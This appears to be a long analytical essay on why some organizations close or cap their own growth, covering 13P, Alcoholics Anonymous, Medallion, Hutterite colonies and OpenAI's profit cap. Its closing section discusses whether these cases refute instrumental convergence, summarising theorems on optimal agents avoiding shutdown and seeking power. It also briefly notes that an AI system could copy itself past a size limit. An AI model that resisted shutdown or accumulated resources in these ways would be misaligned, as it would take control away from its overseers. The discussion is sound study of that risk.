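Thirteen playwrights founded 13P, a New York theater company, in 2003 because they were tired of theaters that gave new plays readings and workshops but never staged them. They agreed to produce one play by each member and then stop. Each playwright took charge of the company for their own production. The last play, Sarah Ruhl's *Melancholy Play*, opened in 2012, and the company then closed.

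The agreement also gave 13P's members a reason to keep the company going until the thirteenth play, but little reason to continue afterward. Members whose plays came late needed the company to survive until their turn, and after the thirteenth play nobody was still waiting. The members could have admitted more playwrights, but they would then have been working mainly for newcomers.

A group with an open-ended mission can still plan its ending by choosing a date. *The Planned Close of an NGO* examines a human rights group that closed after eight years, as planned. Its leaders couldn't say that human rights were secure by then, but they only needed to decide what the group could usefully do in the time it had.

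Malaria No More, an American charity founded in 2006, helped to provide bed nets in Africa and wanted to end malaria deaths there by 2015. In 2011 it said that it planned to close in 2015. It didn't close, probably because the goal was still far away, and went on to work toward ending the disease altogether. The World Health Organization estimated at the time that malaria killed 438,000 people in 2015, most of them in Africa.

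Malaria No More's closing date seems to have been a forecast of when it would succeed. Once the forecast proved wrong, closing on time would have meant abandoning the goal, so it is hard to criticize the charity for continuing. Its decision doesn't show whether it would have closed after succeeding. Malaria deaths can in principle be counted, but success would still have been less clear-cut than a court ruling. The figures are estimates, people can disagree about how close to zero is close enough, and malaria can return when prevention stops.

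Australia's Equality Campaign won almost as clear a victory as Freedom to Marry. It led the yes campaign in the 2017 national postal survey, in which 61.6% of respondents supported same-sex marriage, and Parliament changed the law that December. The organization then became Equality Australia, which works on discrimination and other issues affecting LGBTIQ+ people.

The two marriage campaigns won the same right within three years of each other, but one closed and the other expanded its mission. A clear victory therefore isn't enough to make a campaign disband. Its leaders must also see that victory as the organization's only purpose. The Australians saw a use for a national organization with wider aims, while Wolfson could point to several large American groups that already had such aims.

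### Smaller groups and unfinished peace

These examples are famous partly because their endings were unusual or their victories were large, so Searing's study of eight small, little-known nonprofits is a useful check. Two of the nonprofits that ended had each targeted a particular law or regulation. One disappeared, while the people in the other formed new groups as different bills came up.

Searing finds it fairly intuitive that such groups close, since changing one regulation is a clearer and more attainable mission than ending hunger. But a group can also close after its bill fails, so closing doesn't always mean it won. The group that disappeared also had serious internal conflict, so finishing its task may not have been the main reason it ended. It closed even though it had the most satisfied clients of the eight.

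Like the marriage campaigners who moved to Freedom for All Americans, the members of the group that kept re-forming had learned how to change one law and then used their skills on another.

Peace groups have a much harder time deciding whether they have won. In *Mission Accomplished?* (2018), Sheila Cannon and Karin Kreutzer studied how two Irish peace groups responded to success. They treated success as a problem of identity, because members had to work out what their organization was once it had largely achieved its original purpose.

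The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 largely ended three decades of violence in Northern Ireland. Like the marriage ruling, it had a clear date, so a group that wanted only a political settlement could have closed soon afterward. There was no such date for groups trying to build trust between Catholics and Protestants, since many of their children still went to separate schools and walls still divided some Belfast neighborhoods.

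## Organizations that stay open but cap their own size

Some organizations can never finish their work and disband, but they can refuse to grow past a certain point. Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), in which alcoholics help each other stay sober, will probably never run out of people to help. It has grown to about 2 million members while turning down much of the money people have offered it.

The reason for a cap affects who would gain from removing it. The investment firm Renaissance Technologies keeps its most successful fund small because a bigger one would earn less. Alcoholics Anonymous and the Hutterites, a Christian group living in farming colonies, use caps to protect a way of life. OpenAI limited what its investors could earn, partly to reassure people who were uneasy about a nonprofit taking their money.

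### How Alcoholics Anonymous came to refuse money

Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) published its main rules for itself, the Twelve Traditions, in 1946 and adopted a shorter version at its first international convention in 1950. Under Tradition Seven, every group should support itself and decline outside contributions. The longer version, which AA Grapevine's *Tradition 7* (2011) reprints, also describes large gifts from any source as unwise and warns against letting treasuries keep growing beyond a prudent reserve. Tradition Six warns that money, property and prestige can distract AA from helping alcoholics, and its longer version recommends putting any substantial property into separately managed corporations.

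In its early years, Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) wanted money but couldn't get much. Its *Tradition Seven* (2021) describes what happened when donors did appear. One gave AA a hospital, and almost immediately the donor's son became its main patient and tried to manage it. Another donor gave a group $5,000, which its members fought over for years. Some groups reacted by refusing to hold any money, but they still had to pay rent, and somebody had to answer letters from people asking for help.

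In 1948 a woman left AA $10,000 in her will. The trustees who oversaw its New York office badly needed the money because contributions and book sales no longer covered the office's costs. Some of them wanted to accept this gift and all later ones, since the groups might never fully support the office.

Their opponents pointed out that people still alive had already set aside half a million dollars for AA in their wills. They expected donors to want a say in how AA worked, and members to stop contributing to a rich office. They also thought trustees with plenty of outside money might ignore the members and invent projects to spend it on. They compared the $10,000 to an alcoholic's first drink. The trustees declined the money and resolved to decline all such gifts.

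Niskanen's model of bureaucracy assumes that officials want more money to spend as they choose. The trustees of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) turned such money down because they feared they would behave roughly as he later predicted. This story comes from AA, which is proud of it, but later records show that the policy continued. In 1959 the General Service Conference, an annual meeting that includes delegates from AA's regions, reaffirmed that AA would refuse all bequests, even from members.

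### How the limits on gifts have changed

The conference has since relaxed the rules for members. The table uses the conference's own record, published by Alcoholics Anonymous (2024), and takes the current amounts from *Contributions and Self-Support*, also by Alcoholics Anonymous.

| Year | Most a member may give in a year | Most a member may leave in a will |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | $100 | nothing |
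| 1966 | $100 | $100 |
| 1979 | $500 | $500 |
| 1999 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 2019 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 2026 | $7,500 | $12,500 |

The annual limit is 75 times what it was in 1959. American consumer prices have risen only about elevenfold since then, so the limit is roughly seven times higher in real terms. It still prevents anyone from becoming an important donor. The office budgeted for $11 million in contributions in 2025, so a member who gave the full $7,500 would provide less than 0.1% of the total.

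AA still refuses gifts from nonmembers. It even turns down a discount if a business offers it because the customer is AA, although it accepts the rates that any similar organization would get. In Britain, the board went to Parliament for the right to refuse gifts that a charity might otherwise have had to accept. The Gazette's *Alcoholics Anonymous (Dispositions)* (1985) gave official notice of the bill, which became law in 1986.

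Large sums still tempt people. AA Grapevine's *Too much cash?* (2022) describes a local office that learned a member had left it $150,000. Its board first said it could accept only $10,000, but the rest of the money "weighed on the group's minds". AA San Francisco and Marin recalls that when the conference considered raising the bequest limit to $10,000, some members argued that AA should rely on its whole membership rather than on wealthy people.

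Enforcement is fairly relaxed. The online payment system doesn't block contributions above the limit, so finance staff check for them by hand. Groups can give the national office as much as they like, so a rich member could presumably get around the limit by giving a large sum through a group. This would go against the Tradition's warning about large gifts.

### AA's reserves and its book sales

AA's American and Canadian service board may hold no more than one year's operating expenses in reserve. The conference adopted one year's expenses as a target in 1977, then made it a ceiling in 1987 by replacing "equal to" with "not to exceed". According to *The A.A. Service Manual combined with Twelve Concepts for World Service* (Bill W., 2021), if the reserve exceeds the ceiling, the board has a year to review it and a second year to plan how to reduce it. Since 1988 the main method has been to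 cut book prices.

The reserve has recently been below its ceiling. Alcoholics Anonymous' *Quarterly Report First Quarter 2025* (2025) lists a reserve of $11.9 million at the end of 2024, enough for about six and a half months of expenses, when the board's goal was nine to 12. Limiting the reserve leaves less money for emergencies. When contributions and book sales fell sharply in the pandemic, the A.A. General Service Office (2020) asked to draw $3 million from the reserve.

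The ceiling also limits saving but not spending, so if the office doubled its annual budget, it could double its reserve too. British members have interpreted the same Tradition very differently. Alcoholics Anonymous Great Britain's *Reserves Policy* requires a reserve of more than a year's spending, whereas the ceiling in the United States is one year's spending.

Book sales are a bigger gap in AA's rules. AA refuses gifts from outsiders but sells them books and uses the profit to run its office. The conference was already worried about this in 1975. *Around AA* (1987), a report on that year's conference, described growing dependence on publishing income, more and more of which came from outside AA. Delegates approved a plan to make AA self-supporting within five years through higher contributions and lower book prices.

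Almost four decades later, the 2025 budget projected $8.75 million from literature after production costs, with contributions covering only about 56% of operating expenses. A book buyer has much less influence than a major donor, so the sales don't defeat the whole purpose of Tradition Seven. But they let members leave the bills to somebody else, as the trustees had feared in 1948. According to the service manual, fewer than half of the groups on the office's list had contributed in recent years.

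Alcoholics Anonymous limits where its money comes from and how much it saves. It has never tried to limit its membership, because it exists to help the people who join.

### Why Medallion stays small

Medallion, a hedge fund run by Renaissance Technologies, makes large numbers of trades based on small patterns in market prices. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after them from 1988 to 2018. At 39% a year, $1 billion would grow to about $725 billion in 20 years.

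The Medallion fund stopped taking new outside investors in 1993 and had returned the remaining outsiders' money by the mid-2000s. Current and former employees now own almost all of it. The fund regularly pays out profits instead of reinvesting them all, and it held about $10 billion for much of the 2010s.

The strategy works only up to a certain size because the fund's own trades move prices. If Medallion finds a share that is slightly too cheap, it can buy a small amount before the price changes much. A much larger order would push the price up until the bargain disappeared. Suppose that a fund would earn 80% a year on a very small amount of money, and that its return falls by four percentage points for every $1 billion it holds:

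| Size of fund | Yearly return | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 60% | $3 billion |
| $10 billion | 40% | $4 billion |
| $15 billion | 20% | $3 billion |
| $20 billion | 0% | nothing |

These numbers are invented, but they show why owners who want as much profit as possible might still limit their fund's size. If the return on a fund of size A is a − bA, its profit is aA − bA², which is highest when A = a/(2b). Here a is 0.8 and b is 0.04 per billion dollars, so the best size is $10 billion. If the owners could earn 8% elsewhere, they would stop at $9 billion, because each dollar beyond that would add less than eight cents to the fund's profit.

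This also explains why Medallion excludes outsiders. When a fund is at its best size, an outsider's dollar takes the place of an employee's. Renaissance could charge the outsider a large fee, but its employees keep the whole profit on their own money.

The cap applies to the fund's capital, which is only one measure of size. A US Senate investigation in 2014 found that Medallion had used arrangements with banks to control investments worth many times its own capital. Renaissance also kept growing as a firm. In 2005 it opened a separate fund for outside investors, with a slower strategy that could handle far more money, and it went on to manage tens of billions of dollars for them.

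### Hutterite colonies that divide

The Hutterites share their property and live mostly on the Canadian prairies and in the northern United States. By custom, a colony divides when it reaches roughly 130 to 150 people. It saves for years to buy land and build a new colony. The members then form two groups with a similar mix of ages and skills, and traditionally draw lots to decide which group moves. Since nobody knows who will leave, everyone has a reason to divide the people and property fairly.

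Even if a Hutterite colony can afford to build more houses, it has only one minister, one farm manager and a limited number of other responsible jobs, so many young men would have little to do if it grew large. Hutterites also rely on knowing each other well enough to settle disputes and enforce the rules informally, which becomes harder as a colony grows.

The Hutterite population as a whole has no size limit. It grew from 443 in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, or about 4.3% a year, and is now around 50,000 people in more than 500 colonies. At 4.3% a year, two colonies of 75 formed by a split would each reach 150 and be ready to divide again after about 16 years. Division probably helped the Hutterites grow, because it prevented the quarrels and idleness that they expected in very large colonies.

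Whether the Hutterites limit themselves therefore depends on whether we mean a single colony or the Hutterites as a people. A colony that divides gives up about half its people and a lot of property to a new colony that will have its own leaders. Dividing limits the colony's size, but it is also how the Hutterites as a people expand. Similarly, a size limit on each AI system would not limit the combined size of all its copies if the system could copy itself.

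Hutterite custom limits the size of each colony but not the Hutterites' overall growth, which concerned some of their neighbors. From the 1940s until the early 1970s, the Canadian province of Alberta restricted how much land Hutterites could buy and where. Hutterites responded partly by starting colonies in Saskatchewan and Montana, where Alberta's restrictions did not apply.

### What OpenAI capped

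OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to develop highly capable AI for everyone's benefit. By 2019 it needed much more money than donors were likely to give, so it created a for-profit partnership that could take investment. OpenAI said in its announcement that the first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

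OpenAI capped how much investors could take out, but it didn't cap its own growth. It could hire as many people, buy as many computers and accept as many investors as it wanted. Each new investment had its own cap, so raising more money also increased the total that investors could take out. OpenAI introduced the cap to make rapid growth compatible with its nonprofit mission.

OpenAI negotiated the cap on each investor's returns in advance. The nonprofit kept control of the partnership, and only a minority of its board members could hold a financial stake. Members with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. The public, which was supposed to benefit from the money above the cap, had no vote.

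The public also had trouble finding out what the caps were. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI wouldn't disclose the cap it had agreed with Microsoft. OpenAI had said it expected lower multiples for later investors, and *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". In 2023, The Economist reported that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would reach about 620 times after ten years.

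OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would drop the caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not when there were many strong competitors. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders, and its investors received ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's board. It received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough over 15 years.

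The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps in return for a share of the whole company. For example, if investors had put in $10 billion under caps of ten times their money, they could have taken out at most $100 billion. The table leaves out employees' shares and the foundation's right to additional shares.

| Total value to divide | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
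|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | nothing | $26 billion |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $52 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

In this example, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit only if the company is worth less than about $135 billion. The real figure would depend on caps that OpenAI mostly kept private. But the cap was meant to share the proceeds of an enormous success, and the nonprofit gave up the most in that case.

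### How firmly the caps held

Medallion's cap helps its owners make money. It has lasted for decades, though outsiders would gladly have invested more, because the owners would have lost by letting them in. However, Renaissance let the fund grow from about $5 billion in the early 2000s to about $10 billion as its strategy became able to handle more money. A cap of this kind prevents only growth that would hurt the owners' aim.

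AA and the Hutterites use caps to protect the character of their communities. AA's trustees refused money when they badly needed it, and more than 75 years later, nonmembers still can't donate. The people who could change the rule are mostly members who value what it protects. Even so, members have raised the limits on their own gifts and AA has come to depend on book sales, so the cap has held better where AA stated a clear principle than where it had to choose a number. Hutterite colonies have kept dividing for generations, but this is easier to sustain because the community as a whole doesn't have to stay small.

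OpenAI's cap on returns reassured people that investors wouldn't take most of the benefits of its technology. OpenAI removed the cap after six years, when it wanted to raise far more money from investors who preferred ordinary shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have challenged the change. Instead, they negotiated commitments on safety and the nonprofit's control, and allowed it to go ahead.

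## Which features made the limits hold

Many of these limits were promises that the people who made them, or their successors, could take back. Atlantic's trustees could have voted to keep their endowment, and Alcoholics Anonymous could still decide to accept money from outsiders. Research on commitment explains why such promises are usually weak and what can strengthen them.

### Why a promise to oneself is weak

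People can rely on others to enforce the limits they set on themselves. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them not to release him, whatever he says later. When he hears the song, he orders them to untie him, and they refuse. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who compared the crew to judges whose king has told them to ignore any order of his that breaks established law.

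If Ulysses had only resolved to stay on the ship, instead of having himself tied to the mast, he would have broken his resolution when he heard the Sirens. A promise holds only if breaking it would do its maker more harm than good. When the maker can cancel the promise, breaking it brings little more than embarrassment, so the promise is least likely to hold when the maker most wants to break it.

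Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) showed how a third party can raise the cost of breaking a commitment. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. A seller who knows this has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

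But an outside limit is weak if the person who can cancel it has little reason to keep it. The person on the other side of the bet collects only if the buyer pays too much, which the buyer doesn't intend to do. The bet is therefore worth almost nothing to that person, and Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer them a modest sum to cancel it.

Schelling's lecture *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) returns to enforcement. A lender will sue a borrower who doesn't repay, but nobody has a reason to enforce a man's vow to do twenty push-ups before breakfast. For the same reason, a trust for two nieces is easier to enforce than a charitable trust, which has no particular beneficiary waiting for the money.

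A promise that nobody can cancel has dangers. Schelling imagined a man who arranges to pay a penalty if he smokes, then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well enjoy a cigarette. A procedure that releases him in this case must not also release him whenever he has a craving. A binding closing date would likewise have forced Malaria No More to stop far short of its goal. Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew knew which Ulysses to trust. It is just as hard to say whether to trust the George Soros who wanted his foundations to close or the one who later wanted them to continue.

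Elster was once more willing to see constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself. In the book's Preface and Acknowledgments, he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his mind by telling him that in politics "people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster considers this too stark but close to the truth, and notes that Ulysses, besides having himself tied to the mast, put wax in his rowers' ears.

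Most of these limits also mainly affected people other than those who set them. Rosenwald bound his trustees, Congress bound the Civil Aeronautics Board, and Atlantic's employees lost their jobs because of a decision by Feeney and the board. A limit is easier to set when other people will bear the consequences, but someone must then enforce it after the person who set it has gone.

### Eleven cases compared

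The table compares eleven limits on seven features that might have helped them hold. "Held" means the organization closed by its original end date, closed on reaching its goal, or kept to its cap. "Moved" means somebody postponed the end, and "abandoned" means the organization dropped the limit. A question mark means the answer is unclear, and a dash means the feature doesn't apply.

| Limit | Outsiders can check the end | Ends by default | Money can't be refilled | Holder of renewal power gains nothing from renewal | Staff have somewhere to go | Successor for continuing work | Leaders accept the end | Result |
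|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Philanthropies | yes | partly | yes | no | partly | partly | yes | held |
| Civil Aeronautics Board | yes | yes | no | partly | yes | yes | partly | held |
| Resolution Trust Corporation | yes | yes | no | partly | yes | yes | ? | held |
| Freedom to Marry | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | held |
| 13P | yes | no | ? | yes | ? | – | yes | held |
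| AA's refusal of outside gifts | yes | – | no | no | – | – | yes | held |
| Texas agencies under sunset review | yes | yes | no | partly | ? | partly | no | usually moved |
| Liquidating trust in the 2026 IRS ruling | yes | yes | yes | yes | ? | ? | ? | moved |
| Open Society Foundations | yes | no | no | yes | ? | ? | at first | abandoned |
| Malaria No More's 2015 closing date | partly | no | no | no | ? | ? | ? | abandoned |
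| OpenAI's cap on returns | no | – | no | no | – | – | ? | abandoned |

These entries involve judgment. For example, legislators get only a "partly" for renewal power because they don't work for the agencies they renew but may gain from pleasing the people those agencies serve.

### Knowing when to stop

An end condition that outsiders can check makes it harder for leaders to claim that their work isn't finished. For example, anyone could count 13P's plays. All six limits that held had such a condition, but so did three of the five that failed. Meeting the condition doesn't give leaders a reason to stop. Australia's Equality Campaign, the strongest counterexample, took on wider aims after winning.

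Ending by default is supposed to create the pressure to close that is otherwise missing, because supporters have to act to save the organization. The Civil Aeronautics Board closed under such a rule. But most Texas agencies survive their sunset reviews, and the share that close or merge is about what we would expect without the reviews. The New Deal study was too small to settle whether sunset clauses work. Freedom to Marry had no default ending, and its leaders closed it anyway.

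### Who can keep the organization going

When an organization spends more than its investments earn and can't replace the money, each year of spending makes the decision to close harder to reverse. Atlantic's trustees could easily have changed their minds in 2003, but by 2016 they had little money left to preserve. Many perpetual foundations can't refill their endowments either, but they can last by spending no more than their investments earn.

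Who has the power to renew an organization matters because people whose salaries depend on it tend to find reasons to continue it. 13P's members, by contrast, had little left to gain from the company after its last play. *The Politics of Structural Reform*, a thesis on 142 Norwegian agencies between 1980 and 2014, found that the risk of termination was much higher after a change of government. New ministers may have less reason to protect their predecessors' agencies, although they may also be hostile to them.

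However, people with nothing to gain from renewal may still choose it, as the court did for the liquidating trust and Soros did for his foundations. A stronger arrangement gives the decision to somebody who would lose from renewal, such as the nieces waiting for their trust to pay out.

### What happens to the staff and the work

Employees have less reason to resist a closure if they can easily find other work, as many at Freedom to Marry and the Resolution Trust Corporation could. Atlantic is the best evidence that this feature isn't essential. Its employees outside the United States had few similar places to work, but it still closed on schedule because they had no power to stop it.

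Closing is also easier when another organization can take over work that people still need. The Department of Transportation continued the Civil Aeronautics Board's subsidies for flights to small communities, so those communities had less to fear from the board's closure. But closing an organization this way can change little. The European Coal and Steel Community expired on time, and its members gave up little of what it did.

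Leaders who accept that their organization should end can keep a promise to close it even when nobody can force them to, as Atlantic's trustees and 13P's members did. But a limit that depends on leaders can fail if they change their minds, as Soros did.

### What organizations do once the end is in sight

An organization can accept its closing date and still take full advantage of the time it has left. The best evidence comes from Norwegian municipalities that were about to merge. Many had volunteered to merge, and all knew when they would lose control of their budgets, though they don't count as self-limiting because their resources passed to the merged municipality.

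A municipality about to merge can spend its savings on its own residents and share the cost with its partners. If it will make up 10% of the new municipality and spends 100 million kroner of savings on a swimming pool, about 90 million of that would otherwise have belonged to its partners' residents. Economists call this a common-pool problem.

*Local government amalgamations and pre-merger overspending* (Askim, Houlberg and Klausen, 2023) covers 107 municipalities that merged in January 2020 and 298 that didn't. Parliament settled the mergers in June 2017, so 2018 and 2019 were the last two years of local control. The national government had considered restricting municipal borrowing before the mergers but dropped the idea after protests.

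The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups change over time:

effect = (M₂₀₁₉ − M₂₀₁₅) − (N₂₀₁₉ − N₂₀₁₅)

Here M is the average for merging municipalities and N is the average for the others. Subtracting the second change removes trends that affected every municipality, such as a good year for tax revenue. The researchers also adjusted for population, wealth and the share of council seats held by right-wing parties. These were the results for the final year:

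| Amount per resident | Change among merging municipalities, in kroner | Change as a share of the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Current spending | +2,990 | 4.2% |
| Investment | +4,968 | 33% |
| Operating surplus | −2,298 | 86% |
| Savings and other liquid assets | −3,753 | 40% |
| Long-term debt | no significant change | – |

The figures for investment and savings are less certain because the two groups were not moving quite in parallel before the reform. Current spending had already risen in 2018, while investment rose only in the last year, perhaps because a new school or pool takes longer to plan.

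Smaller partners raised current spending more, as the common-pool theory predicts. A partner overspent by 44 kroner less per resident for each extra percentage point it had of the new municipality's population. A municipality with 10% of the population would overspend by 1,760 kroner more per resident than one with 50%. Smaller partners did not raise investment more. Studies in Sweden, Finland, Germany and Japan have also found more overspending among smaller partners, though one Danish and one Swedish study found that relative size made no difference.

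*How Government Agencies React to Termination Threats* (Askim, Blom-Hansen and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of the same reform, described a last-minute flurry of spending as "hoarding". *Fiscal easing in local governments facing potential merger* (2022) adds that municipalities loosened their budgets before a merger was certain, and even when they wanted it, which is hard to explain as resistance. In *Bargaining, Strategy and Opportunism*, a thesis based on interviews with eight political leaders from four merging municipalities, some leaders said they wanted to secure local services while they still could. The largest municipality accepted some extra spending by its partners to help the merger succeed.

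Social pressure can somewhat restrain overspending before a merger. Askim and Houlberg's survey experiment, *The moderating effects of social norms on pre-merger overspending*, found less support for such spending when it required debt, or when people expected the other merger partners to hold back.

Limits imposed from outside can also help, but they don't prevent all overspending. The borrowing restriction that Norway considered would not have stopped most of it, because municipalities paid for it from surpluses and savings. Denmark imposed much broader controls before its 2007 municipal mergers. In the last two years before the mergers, merging municipalities there did not raise their spending relative to others, but in the final year they still ran down their savings and took on more debt.

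A final burst of spending isn't always a problem. Atlantic's last large grants spent the money on its intended purpose, whereas Norway's merging municipalities spent money they would otherwise have shared with their merger partners. What an organization does near its end therefore depends partly on who will get anything it leaves unspent.

### Why the comparison is weak evidence

Famous closures don't show how often organizations with the same features stayed open. Suppose 1,000 campaigns have a clear finish line and only ten disband after crossing it. If we study only those ten, every case will have a clear finish line, even though 99% of the campaigns with one did not close. The failures in the table help a little, but they are also cases that somebody found interesting enough to write about.

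Starting with organizations that have disappeared doesn't solve this problem. *Organizational Discontinuity in Nonprofit Organizations* (Hernandez Ortiz, 2022) studied American charities that had reported operations in 2003 but showed no sign of activity in 2019. Such a sample includes obscure closures as well as famous ones, but without survivors it can't show which features made closing more likely. Closed charities are also hard to reach because their telephone numbers and email addresses often stop working, so interview studies may mostly cover those that still have someone to contact.

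A better study starts with a full list of organizations and follows all of them. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) did this for 142 independent US federal agencies and found that 74 (52%) had ended by 2011. Agencies that changed their missions before Congress intervened were more likely to end, which suggests that finding a new purpose doesn't reliably save a public body. But the total includes agencies that merged or split, so it doesn't show how many gave up their work.

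The features also tend to occur together. Freedom to Marry had a clear goal, employable staff, capable allies and a founder who wanted to close it, so we can't tell which mattered most. Seven features, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and we have only eleven cases.

A founder's values may lead an organization both to adopt a limit and to keep it. Feeney wanted his fortune spent, so he proposed closing his foundation and helped choose trustees who would do it. The foundation might have closed even without a written statement. A legislature could separate the effect of a rule from that of the values behind it by giving an end date to some new agencies at random and comparing them with the rest. No study of these organizations has had data from such a trial.

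### The features with the best support

For organizations that control their own future, the best-supported feature is having leaders who accept the limit. Atlantic, Freedom to Marry, 13P and AA all kept limits that they had the power to drop. In two of these cases, leaders showed their acceptance well before the end. Feeney's trustees at Atlantic adopted their plan more than a decade before the last grants, and months before the Supreme Court ruled, Wolfson promised Freedom to Marry's staff that they would be paid during the wind-down. This earlier evidence reduces the risk of circular reasoning, which would arise if acceptance were inferred only from the fact that the limits were kept.

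For public bodies, the evidence is strongest for having a successor take over continuing work, although this often means that less really ends. An end condition that outsiders can check seems close to necessary, but it has little effect unless leaders or enforcers want to act on it. The evidence for ending by default is weaker than its popularity with legislators suggests, but it doesn't rule out a useful effect.

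Leaders' acceptance of a limit lasts only as long as they stay in charge, so a limit meant to bind their successors probably needs someone who would lose if it were changed and who has the power to enforce it. Private trusts and loan agreements give someone that role, but nobody had it on the public's behalf when OpenAI dropped its profit cap.

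## Do these cases count against the claim that capable agents seek power?

Freedom to Marry closed while it still had donors, and the trustees of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) turned down money that their office badly needed. These choices seem to conflict with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek resources and survival. The argument against the thesis goes like this:

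1. Organizations are goal-directed agents without evolved drives.
2. If such agents tended to seek resources and survival whatever their goals, these organizations would have done so.
3. They did not.
4. So whether an agent seeks resources and survival depends on its design.

How strong this argument is depends on which version of the thesis we have in mind.

### Three versions of the thesis

Instrumental convergence could be a claim about:

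- all goals, so that every capable agent seeks resources and survival
- most goals, so that an agent with a randomly chosen goal would probably seek them
- the goals that training is likely to produce, so that the AI systems people actually build would probably seek them

Few people defend the claim that capable agents seek power whatever their goals, which one clear counterexample would refute. 13P is a possible counterexample, since its members wanted to produce thirteen plays and closed the company once they had done so. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, quotes Bostrom's more careful claim that even agents that don't value survival for its own sake would care about it to some degree "under a fairly wide range of conditions".

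The claim is that capable agents would seek power under most goals, so a few exceptions don't refute it. To test it, we would need to know how often organizations give up money or shut down when they don't have to. We can't learn this from cases that became famous because the organization closed.

The claim about trained goals matters most for AI safety. Organizations are only indirect evidence about it, because they get their goals from founders, members and legislatures.

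### What a theorem about most goals shows

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes the claim about most goals precise. It uses a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function, which gives each state a number, represents the agent's goal. An optimal policy chooses actions that earn as much reward as possible.

"Most" is defined by considering every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. One action tends to be better than another if, for any reward function, it is better under at least as many of these shuffles as it is worse.

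Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or settle in one of two rooms, and these three states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. An agent that cares about its average reward over the long run will choose the state with a reward of 3. There are six possible orders, each representing a different goal. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, so the agent avoids it under the other four. With nine rooms and ten different rewards, it would choose shutdown under only one goal in ten. The agent avoids shutdown under most goals because the best state is more often one of the rooms, not because it fears death.

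Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open tends to be optimal when one action leads to a copy of all the options another action offers, plus more options. Their result about shutdown applies to agents that maximize long-run average reward, which makes them extremely patient. Such agents tend to avoid dying in Pac-Man, even if their goal has nothing to do with the score.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures, but does not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. It also shows that seeking power is sometimes not the best way to achieve a goal. In one small example, moving to the more powerful of two positions was the best choice for only a third of goals. The paper notes that real tasks often hide information from the agent, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that its results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would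 seek power.

Self-limiting organizations are compatible with the theorem, which allows for a minority of goals that don't lead agents to seek power. If shutdown has the highest reward, an optimal agent shuts down. A campaign whose leaders want it to close after winning has a goal of this kind.

### When survival has a price

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a more general model and reaches a more qualified conclusion. The agent faces a series of choices and chance events that lead to a final outcome. It maximizes expected utility, which means it multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. To represent our ignorance about its goal, Tarsney picks the goal at random, without favoring any outcome in advance.

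Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities that an agent can give to different outcomes. He calls a kind of power weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option with more of it as the option with less. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the option with more, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that option with probability 1.

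If one option offers everything another does and more, a randomly chosen agent is more likely to pick it, so this kind of power is strictly convergent. If the option expands what the agent can do in every direction, as more money might, the convergence is absolute, and the agent would accept some risk to get the extra power.

Tarsney argues that survival seems to offer an agent everything that destruction does and more. A surviving agent could produce the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, and it could also do other things. Tarsney acknowledges that this argument involves some idealization.

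The idealization that survival requires no resources often fails for organizations. To last forever, Atlantic would have had to keep money that it could otherwise give away. Freedom to Marry would have needed donations and staff to stay open, and closing let its allies use both.

Tarsney also proves that no single ranking by power can predict how random agents will choose between every pair of options. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. The table shows the expected utility of each choice if a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0.

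| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are good and one is bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good and three are bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers to rule out the bad outcome while the hard-to-please agent prefers to boost the good one, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goal. Atlantic's trustees faced a similar choice between making large grants for a few years and making smaller ones indefinitely. If neither option clearly gave them more power, we couldn't have used instrumental convergence to predict what they would do, so their decision to close doesn't count against it.

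### Why counting goals may not predict behavior

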